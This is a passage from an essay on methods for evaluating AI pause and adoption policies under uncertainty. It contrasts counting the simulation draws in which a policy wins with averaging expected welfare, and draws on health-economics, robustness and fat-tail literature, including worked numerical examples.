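Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, found nine ways in the literature to present uncertainty about many options. They tested these methods on published models, including one with 37 breast cancer screening strategies and one with 108 strategies for monitoring lung cancer. Acceptability curves became hard to read as the options multiplied, because many similar strategies each won a few draws. In the breast cancer model, one strategy that was best on average won less than 20% of draws. The expected loss curves stayed legible even with 108 strategies. Wolff and colleagues rated the graphs' readability themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence about how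 a minister would read the graphs. They propose a heat map that combines expected loss with the share of draws each strategy wins.

### What guidance asks for

Official guidance doesn't yet reflect this literature. Wolff and colleagues report that the joint task force of the field's two main professional societies recommends the acceptability curve together with the frontier, and they object that neither shows the consequences of a wrong decision. The curve is also in the methods guides of NICE, which decides what treatments the English health service should pay for, and of an expert panel in the United States. Bilcke and Beutels found that many national guidelines omit expected loss curves and that very few analysts use them. Value-of-information analysis has also seen limited use, according to *Exploring the VALUE of Information Analysis Empirical Landscape*, a review by an economist at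 University College Cork.

The recommended pair is still better than what AI studies usually report. Modelers have to compute expected net benefit to draw the frontier, so a reader who understands the frontier can at least see which treatment is best on average.

### How often people still misread the curve

Nobody appears to have counted how many published studies use the curve as a decision rule. Bilcke and Beutels say the practice persists. They cite the guidelines of the committee that advises the British government on vaccination, which describe the cost-effective option as the one most likely to be cost-effective. Maiwenn Al, one of the four economists who invented the curve, blames this practice for many of the complaints about the curve. In *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves revisited* (2013), she argues that its inventors never meant it as a decision rule.

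*Cost-utility analysis of antihypertensive medications in Nigeria* (2013) makes the mistake even though it uses the frontier, which exists to prevent it. The paper describes the frontier as marking the points where one drug replaces another as the most likely to be optimal. Those are the points where the ordinary acceptability curves cross, whereas the frontier switches drugs where one drug's expected net benefit overtakes another's.

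A 2024 trial report, *Cost-effectiveness of Transforaminal epidural steroid injections for patients with ACUTE sciatica*, interprets a probability of 0.7 to mean that a treatment will be cost-effective in 70% of cases. But the simulation describes uncertainty about one fact, the treatment's average costs and effects. If the health service adopts the treatment, it either is cost-effective or isn't. People make the same mistake with AI when they take "pausing is optimal in 30% of simulations" to mean that a pause would be optimal in three cases out of ten, as if governments would face the decision many times.

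The closest thing to an error rate is for a different mistake, miscalculating cost-effectiveness ratios. McCord, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency of ICER Miscalculation and Misinterpretation in Published Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, checked 132 studies from 2017 that compared more than two treatments and found errors in the ratios of 62% of them. Most often, the economists had compared every treatment with one common alternative instead of with the next best one. The audit didn't cover acceptability curves, so the error rate for those could be higher or lower. But many of these economists made mistakes when comparing more than two options, even though their field has textbooks and official guidance on the subject.

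## The case for reporting the share of draws

Many health economists now warn against choosing treatments by the share of draws. But many planners of reservoirs, forests and flood defenses deliberately count scenarios because they don't trust any probabilities they could use to compute an average, and the same worry applies to AI.

### Counting when nobody trusts the prior

McPhail, Maier and colleagues define *deep uncertainty* in *Robustness Metrics* as a situation in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how much its outcomes matter or what outside conditions it will face. They can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood. Disputes over an AI pause fit this description well. Expected welfare then depends on made-up probabilities, so a planner could reasonably look for a policy that does well under as many conditions as possible.

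The management scientist Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind, the *domain criterion*, in the early 1960s. Starr considered every possible way of assigning probabilities to the states of the world, weighted each equally, and favored the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of these assignments.

In the example where AI is either safe or dangerous, slowing down has the highest expected welfare whenever the probability of danger is between 28% and 83%. That range covers about 56% of the possible probabilities, compared with 28% for continuing and 17% for halting, so Starr's rule selects slowing down. Yet slowing down is not the best policy in any draw. Starr's rule compares expected welfare within each probability distribution and then counts the distributions in which each policy does best, so it lends little support to counting the draws in which a policy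 is best.

Other planners have since used the name for a simpler count. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) applies it to the percentage of scenarios in which a harvest plan meets a minimum standard. The decision-maker can set the standard to match how cautious she is. The earlier *Robustness of Water Resources Systems* (Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger, 1982) defines robustness as the likelihood that a project's cost will stay within a chosen margin of the lowest possible cost under the conditions that actually occur.

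Both definitions credit a policy for being good enough, whereas the share of draws credits it only for being the best. This matters for compromises such as slowing down, which is within 10 welfare units of the best policy in every draw, while continuing and halting are that close in only half of them. But if we shrink the margin to 9 units, all three policies score 50%. The scores therefore depend mostly on the choice of margin, and a policy that misses the margin by one unit scores the same as one that ends in extinction.

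A more careful method is *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American policy research institute. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) lists it among methods that look for scenarios in which a plan is vulnerable before anyone assigns likelihoods. The analyst simulates a proposed plan under a wide range of assumptions and works out which conditions the failures have in common. Officials then judge whether those conditions are likely enough to justify a different plan.

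In the example where continuing yields 99 in most draws but 79 when extinction risk is high, and pausing always yields 97, such an analyst would report that continuing fails when the risk is high, and that pausing is worth it if the chance of high risk is above 10%. Officials who put that chance at 15% and officials who put it at 40% could then agree to pause without settling on a prior. I think this is the best answer so far to the problem of untrustworthy priors. It doesn't use the share of runs a plan wins, because the analyst chose the runs to explore the possibilities, so that share doesn't measure how likely the plan is to do better.

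### The count needs a distribution too

A modeler who reports a share of draws has to draw the inputs from a prior distribution. If she distrusts that prior too much to average welfare over it, she should also distrust a share computed from it.

Suppose all she knows is that the extinction risk from adopting AI is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%. One modeler draws the risk uniformly, so that every percentage point is equally likely. Another draws it log-uniformly, so that a risk between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. Both could say they have no opinion about where in the range the risk lies. The table applies their draws to Jones's singularity case, where not adopting AI is better if the risk is above 7.1%, and also includes a wider range of risks.

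| Range of the risk | Distribution | Share favoring staying away | Mean risk | Higher expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 20% | Uniform | 65% | 10.1% | Staying away |
| 0.1% to 20% | Log-uniform | 20% | 3.8% | Adopting |
| 0.1% to 50% | Uniform | 86% | 25.1% | Staying away |
| 0.1% to 50% | Log-uniform | 31% | 8.0% | Staying away |

Changing the scale reverses the majority under both ranges, but it reverses the expected-welfare optimum only under the narrower one. Counting draws therefore doesn't free the modeler from choosing a prior. Other ranges would give other patterns, so this doesn't prove that the expected-welfare optimum is generally more stable than the majority.

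Starr's rule has the same weakness, because it depends on how the planner lists the states. Dividing "AI is safe" into three states with identical welfare changes nothing about AI, but if she does this and again treats every assignment of probabilities alike, continuing is best in 62% of assignments and slowing down in 37%.

Health economists face a similar problem even though they have far more data. Their best-practice guidance recommends default distributions, chosen mostly to fit the range of values an input can take. Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, calls the use of these defaults "a matter of convenience" because modelers have no sure way to check that they chose the right one. He proposes that modelers state only what they know about an input, such as its minimum, maximum and mean, and then work out the limits these facts place on its distribution.

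His formulas show that the same knowledge of the risk can tell us much more about one summary than the other. Suppose we know only that the risk lies between 0% and 100% and averages 16.2%, the mean of the AI researchers' answers. In Jones's singularity case, that is enough to show that staying away has the higher expected welfare, but the share of draws favoring it could be anything from about 10% to 100%. If we instead knew only the range and the median, 5%, we would know that at most half of the draws favor staying away. But the mean could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%, so we couldn't tell which policy has the higher expected welfare.

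Defenders of robust decision making can accept all this, because they don't present their counts as probabilities. Their useful finding is a condition such as "staying away is better if the risk is above 7.1%", which is the same in every row of the table.

### The share as a test of firmness

A more modest defense is that the share of draws shows how firmly a conclusion holds, though nobody should use it to choose a policy. If continuing has the highest expected welfare, the recommendation to continue looks solid when continuing is also best in 95% of draws and shaky when it is best in only 35%.

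The closest formal concept to this idea is the *probability of optimality*, which appears in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015), a review of ways to test decisions based on imperfect models. Watson and Holmes start with the usual table of draws and losses. They replace the draws' equal weights with random ones, which gives a slightly different prior, and find the action with the lowest expected loss under that prior. They repeat this many times, and an action's probability of optimality is the fraction of these priors under which it has the lowest expected loss. A number α (alpha) controls how far the weights stray from equal, and a high α means that the modeler trusts her original prior.

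This method also uses expected loss to pick the winner under each prior. The share of draws is the extreme case in which α approaches zero. Each reweighting then puts nearly all the weight on one draw, so the method counts the draws that each action wins. The next table shows this calculation for pausing in the 97/99/79 example, where the original prior gives high extinction risk a 20% probability.

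| α | Typical deviation of that probability from 20% | Probability that pausing is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 40 points | 20% |
| 1 | 28 points | 41% |
| 10 | 12 points | 77% |
| 100 | 4 points | 99.8% |

Someone who thinks her 20% could easily be off by 12 points should still be fairly confident in pausing, because pausing remains the better policy unless the probability is below 10%. The share of draws, 20%, corresponds to the confidence of a modeler who thinks the true prior puts all its probability on one possibility but doesn't know which one. So the share is a poor measure of how firm the recommendation is, if "firm" means that it would survive a reasonable change to the prior.

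How robust a decision looks also depends on how we change the probabilities of the draws. Watson and Holmes test a fictitious choice between funding a vaccine and keeping the existing treatment, in a model with 28 uncertain parameters. The existing treatment has a slightly lower expected loss but more variable results. It stays ahead when they reweight the draws at random, but vaccination overtakes it after a very small change when they look for the worst nearby distribution for each action.

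Their second example is a real medical problem, choosing the age to start breast cancer screening and how often to repeat it. Of 32 schedules, the one with the lowest expected loss starts at age 59 and repeats every 15 months. Watson and Holmes compare it with the next five. When they put little trust in the model, the schedule most likely to be optimal starts at 59 and repeats every 18 months, and it has the highest expected loss of the six. The six expected losses are nearly the same, though, so choosing the wrong schedule among them adds little expected loss.

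Watson and Holmes therefore distinguish *decision robust* problems, in which small changes to the model don't change the best action, from *loss robust* problems, in which small changes leave the expected loss of the chosen action about the same. The screening problem is loss robust but not decision robust. A low share for the recommended AI policy could mean that several policies are nearly equally good, as in the screening problem, or that the policy is a gamble with terrible outcomes in some draws. Expected loss is small in the first case and large in the second, so it distinguishes them.

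### Draws as voters

Some studies use experts' answers as their draws. The share favoring a pause is then the fraction of experts whose estimates imply that a pause is best. This resembles the result of a vote, which has advantages when people disagree. Nobody has to decide whose beliefs deserve more weight, and one person with an extreme estimate can't outweigh everyone else. If people also disagree about values, no average will seem neutral to all of them. *How should diverse stakeholder interests shape evaluations of complex water resources systems*, which studies a river transfer project in southern India, cites varied interests and attitudes to risk as reasons it is hard to agree on a measure for ranking the options.

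Most simulations don't resemble a vote, because even ten million draws from one modeler's prior represent a single opinion. The classic argument for trusting a majority is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a large group will almost certainly choose correctly if its members judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. Draws from a prior aren't judgments, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a majority of them.

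A vote among people can also give a different result from a count of draws, because people know that they are uncertain. If everyone in a group thought that AI was equally likely to be safe or dangerous, they would all vote to slow down, which has the highest expected welfare at those odds. A modeler who turned the group's beliefs into draws would find that half the draws favor continuing, half favor halting and none favor slowing down.

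Surveys of experts are closer to a vote than simulation draws are, because each answer comes from a person who has formed a view. Of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 41% and 50% gave an answer above Jones's 7.1% cutoff. In a vote, they would narrowly lose to colleagues who thought adoption worth the risk, or at best tie. Whether that result should decide the matter depends on who has the right to vote, and these researchers are a small part of the population that would bear the risk.

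Even in a fair vote, people usually have some way to show how much they care. Suppose that 100 voters stand in for the draws of the 97/99/79 example. Eighty believe that they would each lose 2 units from a pause, and 20 believe that they would each gain 18. In a simple vote, they would reject the pause by 80 to 20. But if welfare can change hands, each of the 20 could offer to give up 12 units, so that each of the 80 receives 3. By their own estimates, the majority would then gain 1 unit each from a pause and the minority 6, so all 100 would vote for it. A head count is therefore a poor guide even to what the voters themselves would accept if they could bargain. The deal doesn't prove that pausing is better, since they agree to it partly because they disagree about the facts.

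### Rare extremes and fanaticism

The objection to expected welfare that philosophers take most seriously is that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can determine which policy ranks highest. (Rare draws also make the average hard to compute accurately, but that is a separate problem.) In Bostrom's 2009 story, an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal almost certainly won't get it, but the reward is so large that its expected value exceeds the wallet's.

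Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if, for any guaranteed good outcome and any chance of a prize, however small, it prefers the gamble when the prize is large enough. Many people take this as a sign that the theory is wrong. They may react the same way to Growiec and Prettner's planner, who would give up a substantial share of consumption because of an extinction risk that never exceeds one in a million. If a few extreme draws can outweigh all the others, counting draws looks like a sensible safeguard.

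The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism has its own problems. It seems reasonable to trade a guaranteed good outcome for a prize a million times better if that means giving up only 1% of the probability, and to make the same trade again from there. After a thousand such trades the probability of winning is about 0.004%, and if each trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed outcome. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to claim either that some small drop in probability is so bad that no prize could make up for it, or that a series of improvements can leave us worse off.

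Anyone who still wants to avoid fanaticism can put a limit on welfare or treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, wellbeing in Jones's model can't rise above 7 however rich people become, so no economic boom can outweigh everything else, though the number of future people could still grow without limit. Ignoring small probabilities would change the recommendation in an example where pausing wins 1% of draws by 500 units and loses the rest by 4, if the threshold were above 1%. It would make no difference in the 97/99/79 example, where the deciding outcome has a probability of 20%. With either method, we would still compare the sizes of the outcomes that remain.

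The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a different approach in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person may care about how the possible outcomes of a choice are spread, apart from how much she values each outcome. In her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, the value of an option with two possible outcomes is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of something better counts for only 25%, so a cautious person gives more weight to the worst case.

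With r(p) = p², continuing in the 97/99/79 example has a value of 79 + 0.64 × 20, or 91.8, so pausing leads by more than it does in expected welfare. In the example where continuing brings a boom worth 120 in 20% of draws and 95 otherwise, continuing has a value of 95 + 0.04 × 25, or 96. Pausing yields a certain 97, so it is now the better choice despite its lower expected welfare. Buchak's theory and the share of draws both favor pausing here, since it is better in 80% of draws. But if the boom were worth 200 instead of 120, continuing would have a value of 99.2 and would be better than pausing, while the share favoring a pause would still be 80%. When AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, the same cautious person values slowing down at 87, halting at 75 and continuing at 70, so she chooses to slow down, although that policy is not the best in any draw.

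No choice of r makes Buchak's theory rank policies by how often they win. Suppose a study has ten equally likely draws. Policy A yields 1 in the first, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10 in the last. Policy B yields 2 through 10 in the first nine draws and 1 in the last. B beats A in 90% of draws. But both policies have the same chance of yielding each level of welfare, so ordinary expected utility and Buchak's theory both rank them as equally good, whatever the attitude to risk. To prefer B because it wins more often, we would have to treat falling short by 9 units as no worse than falling short by 1.

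### Choosing without a prior

Economists have several rules for people who don't want to assign probabilities. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* uses the same losses as expected loss, which are each policy's shortfalls against the best policy in each draw. It picks the policy whose largest loss is smallest, instead of averaging the losses. In the safe-or-dangerous example, the largest loss is 10 for slowing down and 30 for each of the other two policies, so minimax regret picks slowing down.

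Minimax regret can be useful, but its results depend heavily on which scenarios the modeler includes. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studied the rule because officials used it to decide how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy several years ahead. He proves that, when the cost curves have the usual bowl shape, two extreme scenarios determine the answer, and the others matter only if one becomes more extreme than those two. In the 97/99/79 example, minimax regret favors pausing because the largest loss is 2 for pausing and 18 for continuing. It would still favor pausing if high extinction risk had a probability of one in a thousand, even though continuing would then be better by almost 2 units on average.

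Zachary also points out that the choice between two options can depend on a third. Suppose continuing yields 100 if AI is safe and 70 if it is dangerous, and slowing down yields 80 and 85. The largest regret is 15 for continuing and 20 for slowing down, so the rule favors continuing. Now add a permanent ban that yields 50 and 95. The ban has the largest regret of the three, 50, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But it raises the best achievable welfare in the dangerous state to 95, which raises the largest regret from continuing to 25. The largest regret from slowing down is still 20, so the rule now favors slowing down. Adding a third option can also change which of two options has the larger share of draws.

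These rules often disagree even in simple problems. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, describe someone who draws 50 balls from an urn and guesses what fraction of the urn's balls are black, with a penalty for the squared error. She could report the fraction in her sample or move it a tenth of the way toward one half. Maximin and minimax regret favor the adjusted guess. Expected payoff favors the sample fraction if every possible fraction is equally likely. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) finds larger gaps in a pricing problem. A pricing rule designed to do well on the worst-case ratio of revenue to the best possible revenue achieves 93% of what is possible on regret, but its worst-case revenue can be as low as 68% of the best achievable. McPhail and colleagues found that the ranking of options in three water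 management studies could change with the measure used.

A planner who gives up on a prior still has to choose a decision rule and justify it. Maximin and minimax regret both use the sizes of the outcomes, and neither involves counting the draws in which each policy does better.

### Gan's guarantee over a range

Gan's model of AI pacing shows what a policy without a full prior might look like. The uncertain input is how much protection a month of safety research provides. He measures it relative to a *fitted productivity*, a value he chose so that the model reproduces the forecasts of the AI Futures Project. The regulator decides which values she can rule out, without assigning probabilities to any of them, and then looks for a rule that stays within two limits at all the others. The first limit caps the risk of catastrophe at about 4.9% a month for three leading companies together. The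 second is that no stage of AI development may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival country can't overtake.

The rule that Gan examines most closely has two phases. For the first 12 months, the companies put all their computing power into safety research. Then they follow the development path they would have taken without the rule, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in his scenario, so by then it has quadrupled, and the same research takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%. The rest goes to safety research until development is complete.

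Gan finds that this rule keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe under the rule is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with the fitted productivity. This comparison slightly understates the rule's benefit, because the risk at full speed would exceed 75% if safety research were that unproductive. At the fitted productivity, the rule lowers the risk to 2%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two, because the companies serve nobody until development is complete.

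The guarantee avoids the problem with the uniform and log-uniform draws because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution above 0.69. In the planners' terms, Gan requires a policy to give acceptable results in 100% of the allowed cases, and that share stays at 100% however we weight those cases. The regulator still has to choose the lower limit on productivity. If the regulator can't rule out productivity below 0.57, no rule can keep both promises. If the limit is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether a rule can. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so a regulator doesn't yet have the evidence to defend a limit of 0.69.

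The 8% and the 75% also depend on the rest of the scenario. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment about an 18-month period of very rapid progress. Gan notes that other forecasts are much lower. He finds the same productivity limits if he starts from 25%, 10% or 5%, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. He assumes that the danger ends when development is complete, that computing power keeps growing under any rule, and that companies obey the rule. He also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects people fully against later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value, the rule would need safety research to be more productive than the fitted value.

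The ceiling alone guarantees less than it may seem to, since a risk of 4.9% a month over 30 months would allow a total risk of up to 77%. The 8% figure depends on the particular rule, which keeps the risk far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan's guarantee also doesn't settle whether the protection is worth two and a half years without AI services. To decide that, a government would have to compare the two on one scale and judge how likely each level of productivity is, which again requires a prior.

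## Averaging welfare across draws: units and rare extreme cases

A government that accepts a prior still has to average welfare across draws. That average can be unreliable if welfare is on different scales in different draws, or if a few rare draws account for most of it. The share of draws favoring a pause avoids both problems because it depends only on how the policies rank within each draw, which is probably a large part of its appeal.

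### Draws on different scales

Suppose that two draws are equally likely.

| | Pausing | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Draw 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9 |
| Average after multiplying draw 1 by ten | 54.5 | 63 |

Multiplying every welfare figure in draw 1 by ten changes no choice within that draw, because a utility function and ten times that function describe the same preferences. Each policy is still better in one draw, but the policy with the higher average switches from pausing to continuing. Adding a constant to every figure in a draw would not change which policy has the higher average, since it shifts both averages equally.

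Modelers can rescale draws like this by accident if the curvature of utility (how quickly extra consumption loses its value) is one of the random inputs. In Jones's model with a one-time risk, suppose consumption grows 10% a year if society adopts AI and 2% if it doesn't, and adoption carries a 20% risk of extinction. Half of the draws have logarithmic utility and half have a risk-aversion coefficient, γ, of 2. With today's consumption set at 1, adopting AI gives 90 more units of welfare than not adopting it in the logarithmic draws and 52 fewer in the others, for an average gain of 19.

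Now suppose the modeler enters consumption in dollars, so that today's level is 40,000 instead of 1. Under logarithmic utility, this only adds a constant, so the lead is still 90. With γ = 2, utility depends on 1/c, so every difference becomes 40,000 times smaller and the deficit of 52 shrinks to 0.0013. Adopting would then have the higher average even if 99% of the draws had γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner normalize utility partly to prevent the choice of units from affecting the comparison.

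### Putting the draws on one scale

Converting welfare into a *consumption equivalent*, the amount of consumption people would trade for it, also removes the effect of units. Jones does this by dividing welfare by marginal utility, the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption. Because he sets today's consumption at 1, marginal utility at that level is 1 for every γ, so the 90 and the 52 are already in years of today's consumption.

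The result still depends on the consumption level at which the modeler measures marginal utility. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich under logarithmic utility, but only a quarter as much if γ is 2. If the modeler divides by the marginal utility of a person with twice today's consumption, adopting is better by 180 in the logarithmic draws and worse by 207 in the others, so not adopting is better by 13 on average. The recommendation switches to not adopting at about 1.7 times today's consumption, a level the economy would reach in 28 years at 2% growth. Today's level seems the natural choice because it is the decision-makers' own, but someone who thinks mainly of later generations could defend a higher one.

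Dividing by marginal utility is also exact only for small changes, and the changes here are large. In the logarithmic draws, people without AI would need six times as much consumption in every future year to be as well off as if they had adopted it. In the draws with γ = 2, no increase in consumption, even an infinite one, could compensate people for the 20% risk.

A different remedy is to normalize each draw. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) discusses the same problem among people, where a rule that maximizes total utility gives everything to anyone who reports enormous utilities. Rescaling everyone's utilities to a common range prevents this. A modeler could likewise give the best policy in each draw a 1 and the worst a 0. With two policies, however, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0 regardless of the margin, so each policy's average is the share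 of draws it wins. With more policies, the result depends on which policies are included. In the two-draw example, pausing and continuing would tie at 0.5. Adding a terrible third policy that yields 0 in draw 1 and 6 in draw 2 would raise pausing's average to 0.92 and leave continuing's at 0.5.

The same paper notes that Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying welfare across draws would put pausing first in the two-draw example both before and after the rescaling. But if continuing led to certain extinction in even one draw, however unlikely, its product would be zero, and it would rank below any policy with positive welfare in every draw.

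A better normalization uses two outcomes that don't depend on the policies, such as extinction at 0 and a year of life at today's consumption at 1. In the AI example, this gives the same ranking as measuring welfare in years of today's consumption, because Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption for every γ. The two scales differ if the value of life varies between draws, and the modeler then has to decide whether a dollar or a life counts equally in every draw. Suppose a person's remaining life is equally likely to be worth anything from 90 to 270 years of consumption, the range in Jones's simulations. The planner should value a life at 180 years of consumption if a dollar counts equally, and at 164 if a life does. The choice hardly matters here, but it could with a wider range.

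I think it is safest to keep value judgments, such as the curvature of utility, out of the random draws. The modeler then draws only the factual inputs and reports a separate result for each curvature. Jones fixes γ at 2 throughout his simulations, and Growiec and Prettner report results for 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. In the AI example, the modeler would report that adopting is better than staying away under logarithmic utility and worse if γ is 2, which is more useful than either average.

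This method has drawbacks. Four curvatures and three discount rates make 12 sets of results, and if they disagree, an official who wants to weigh them against each other needs a common scale again. It is also debatable whether curvature is a value judgment. Growiec and Prettner take their range from estimates of how people behave, but they add that curvatures of 1 or below could represent a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion deciding whether to deploy the technology. The right number then depends partly on who makes the decision.

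### The chance of missing a rare case

Suppose pausing lowers welfare by 1 unit in 999 of every 1,000 cases and raises it by 5,000 in the other. Its average gain is (5,000 − 999)/1,000, or about 4, so pausing has the higher expected welfare. But a run of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of missing the rare case. Pausing then lowers welfare by 1 in every draw, and the modeler recommends continuing. Because all the draws agree, the estimated error is zero, so nothing in the output indicates that the rare case is missing.

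The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical distance between it and the true value that results from using a random sample. With n draws, the standard errors are

share: √(p(1 − p)/n)

mean: σ/√n

where p is the true share and σ is the standard deviation of the welfare difference between the policies. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of a share can't exceed 1.6 percentage points, however extreme the welfare figures are. In this example it is 0.1 points. The standard deviation of the welfare difference is 158, so the standard error of the mean is 5, which is larger than the mean itself. The modeler can estimate the share much more precisely, but it leaves out the 5,000.

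Halving either error takes four times as many draws. With 10,000 draws, only about one run in 2,000 would favor continuing. Reducing the standard error of the mean to a tenth of the mean takes about 156,000 draws. A model with a few formulas can run that many quickly, but one that needs a minute per draw would take 108 days.

The way to reduce the error with the least computation is to use *paired draws*, running every policy on the same parameter values. Suppose welfare has a standard deviation of 50 under each policy, and the two results have a correlation of 0.98 because most inputs affect both policies alike. The difference then has a standard deviation of only 10. With separate draws for each policy, it would be 71, and the modeler would need 50 times as many draws for the same precision. She should compute the standard error from the differences, since the separate errors of the two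 means ignore the correlation. The share also requires pairing, because separate draws would compare pausing in one possible world with continuing in another. Pairing can't solve the one-in-1,000 problem, where the difference between the policies comes from the rare case.

*Importance sampling* does address that problem. The modeler draws the rare cases more often than the prior implies, then weights each case by its prior probability divided by the probability with which she draws it. If she draws the rare case half of the time, it gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the ordinary case gets 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. The weighted results are a gain of 10 and a loss of about 2, which still average 4. With 1,000 draws, the standard error falls from 5 to 0.19. Ordinary sampling would need almost 700,000 draws to reach that precision.

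To use this method, the modeler must know which inputs produce the extreme cases. In a study of an AI pause, these would probably include draws with a high extinction risk and draws that combine explosive growth with utility that levels off slowly. If she oversampled only the first group, her estimate for the second could get worse. Importance sampling also relies on the prior, and she can't check the prior by changing how she samples from it. If the rare case had a probability below 1 in 5,001 instead of 1 in 1,000, continuing would have the higher expected welfare.

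To check how much a result depends on a few draws, the modeler can sort the draws by the absolute size of the welfare difference and compute how much of the mean difference comes from the largest 1%. In the example where pausing yields 97 and continuing yields 99 or 79, these draws account for 9% of pausing's average gain, and pausing stays ahead without them. In the one-in-1,000 example, they account for about 125% of the gain, so the remaining draws have a negative total and pausing loses without them.

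A high figure does not justify deleting the extreme draws. In *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. He points out that most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are just as improbable. A high figure means the modeler's work is most needed on the probability and welfare of the extreme cases.

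### When the average may not exist

In the worst case, the average is infinite and no number of draws is enough to estimate it. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers a society that doesn't know how much warming could reduce its consumption. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, extremely low consumption is so unlikely that the average value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite.

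If society has to infer the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, it can't rule out a much larger one. The distribution it should use then has a *fat tail*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. With standard utility functions, each one-unit drop in log consumption multiplies the value of extra consumption by the same factor. That value eventually grows faster than the probability falls, so its average is infinite. Weitzman called this result, which holds for any finite number of observations, the *dismal theorem*.

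If a model's expected welfare is infinite, every simulation run still has a finite average. But that average tends to keep rising as the modeler adds draws, and the standard error no longer measures how precise it is.

The share of draws and the median are still defined in this case. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that expected utility is undefined when utility is unbounded and has fat tails, while a quantile such as the median always exists. But in the one-in-1,000 example, the median result of pausing is a loss of 1 whether the rare gain is 5,000 or 5 billion.

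Weitzman makes the average finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value of a life. With γ = 2 and a life worth 100 years of consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. With 1,000 years instead, to represent the value of civilization, it is about 0.1%.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) provides a simple model for testing such floors. Warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, which makes an extra unit of consumption worth (1 + T)² times as much. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both imply about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. The table uses his formulas to show the average value of an extra unit of consumption under several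 floors. Without warming, this value would be 1.

| Floor on consumption | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| None | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a 10% floor, the thin-tailed distribution gives a slightly stronger case for cutting emissions, so Pindyck argues that knowing whether a tail is fat is not enough to choose a policy. Below 10%, the fat-tailed average grows about fivefold each time the floor falls by a factor of ten. This supports Weitzman's warning that a simulation "must go very deep" into the tail to be credible.

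### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus accepts that tails can matter but doubts that Weitzman's theorem applies to climate change. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) shows in a simplified version that the average value of extra consumption is infinite only if risk aversion exceeds one plus the Pareto exponent, which is smaller for fatter tails. Across economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found exponents mostly between 3.7 and 4.5, but only about 2.4 for the very worst collapses. At an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for this average to be infinite, which he considers higher than economists normally observe. Weitzman argues that past data reveal little about events outside past experience, and collapses that countries survived are weak evidence about extinction.

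Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies. An asteroid might threaten an infinite loss, but if no policy could prevent the impact, the threat would not affect which policy is best. Likewise, a catastrophe that is equally likely and equally bad whether AI development pauses or continues cancels out if the modeler averages the differences between paired results instead of subtracting one average from the other. That leaves only the extremes that a pause affects.

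Nordhaus suggests testing whether the tail determines the best policy by changing the cutoff below which events are considered too rare to include. For example, a building code might ignore earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years and ban construction within 100 meters of a fault. The analyst then repeats the calculation for earthquakes that occur once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the required distance converges, the analysis gives an optimal distance, although rare earthquakes may still affect it a great deal. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 meters, no optimal policy exists. A modeler can run the same test on an AI pause by raising the highest extinction risk or growth rate in the prior step by step and checking whether the recommendation stops changing.

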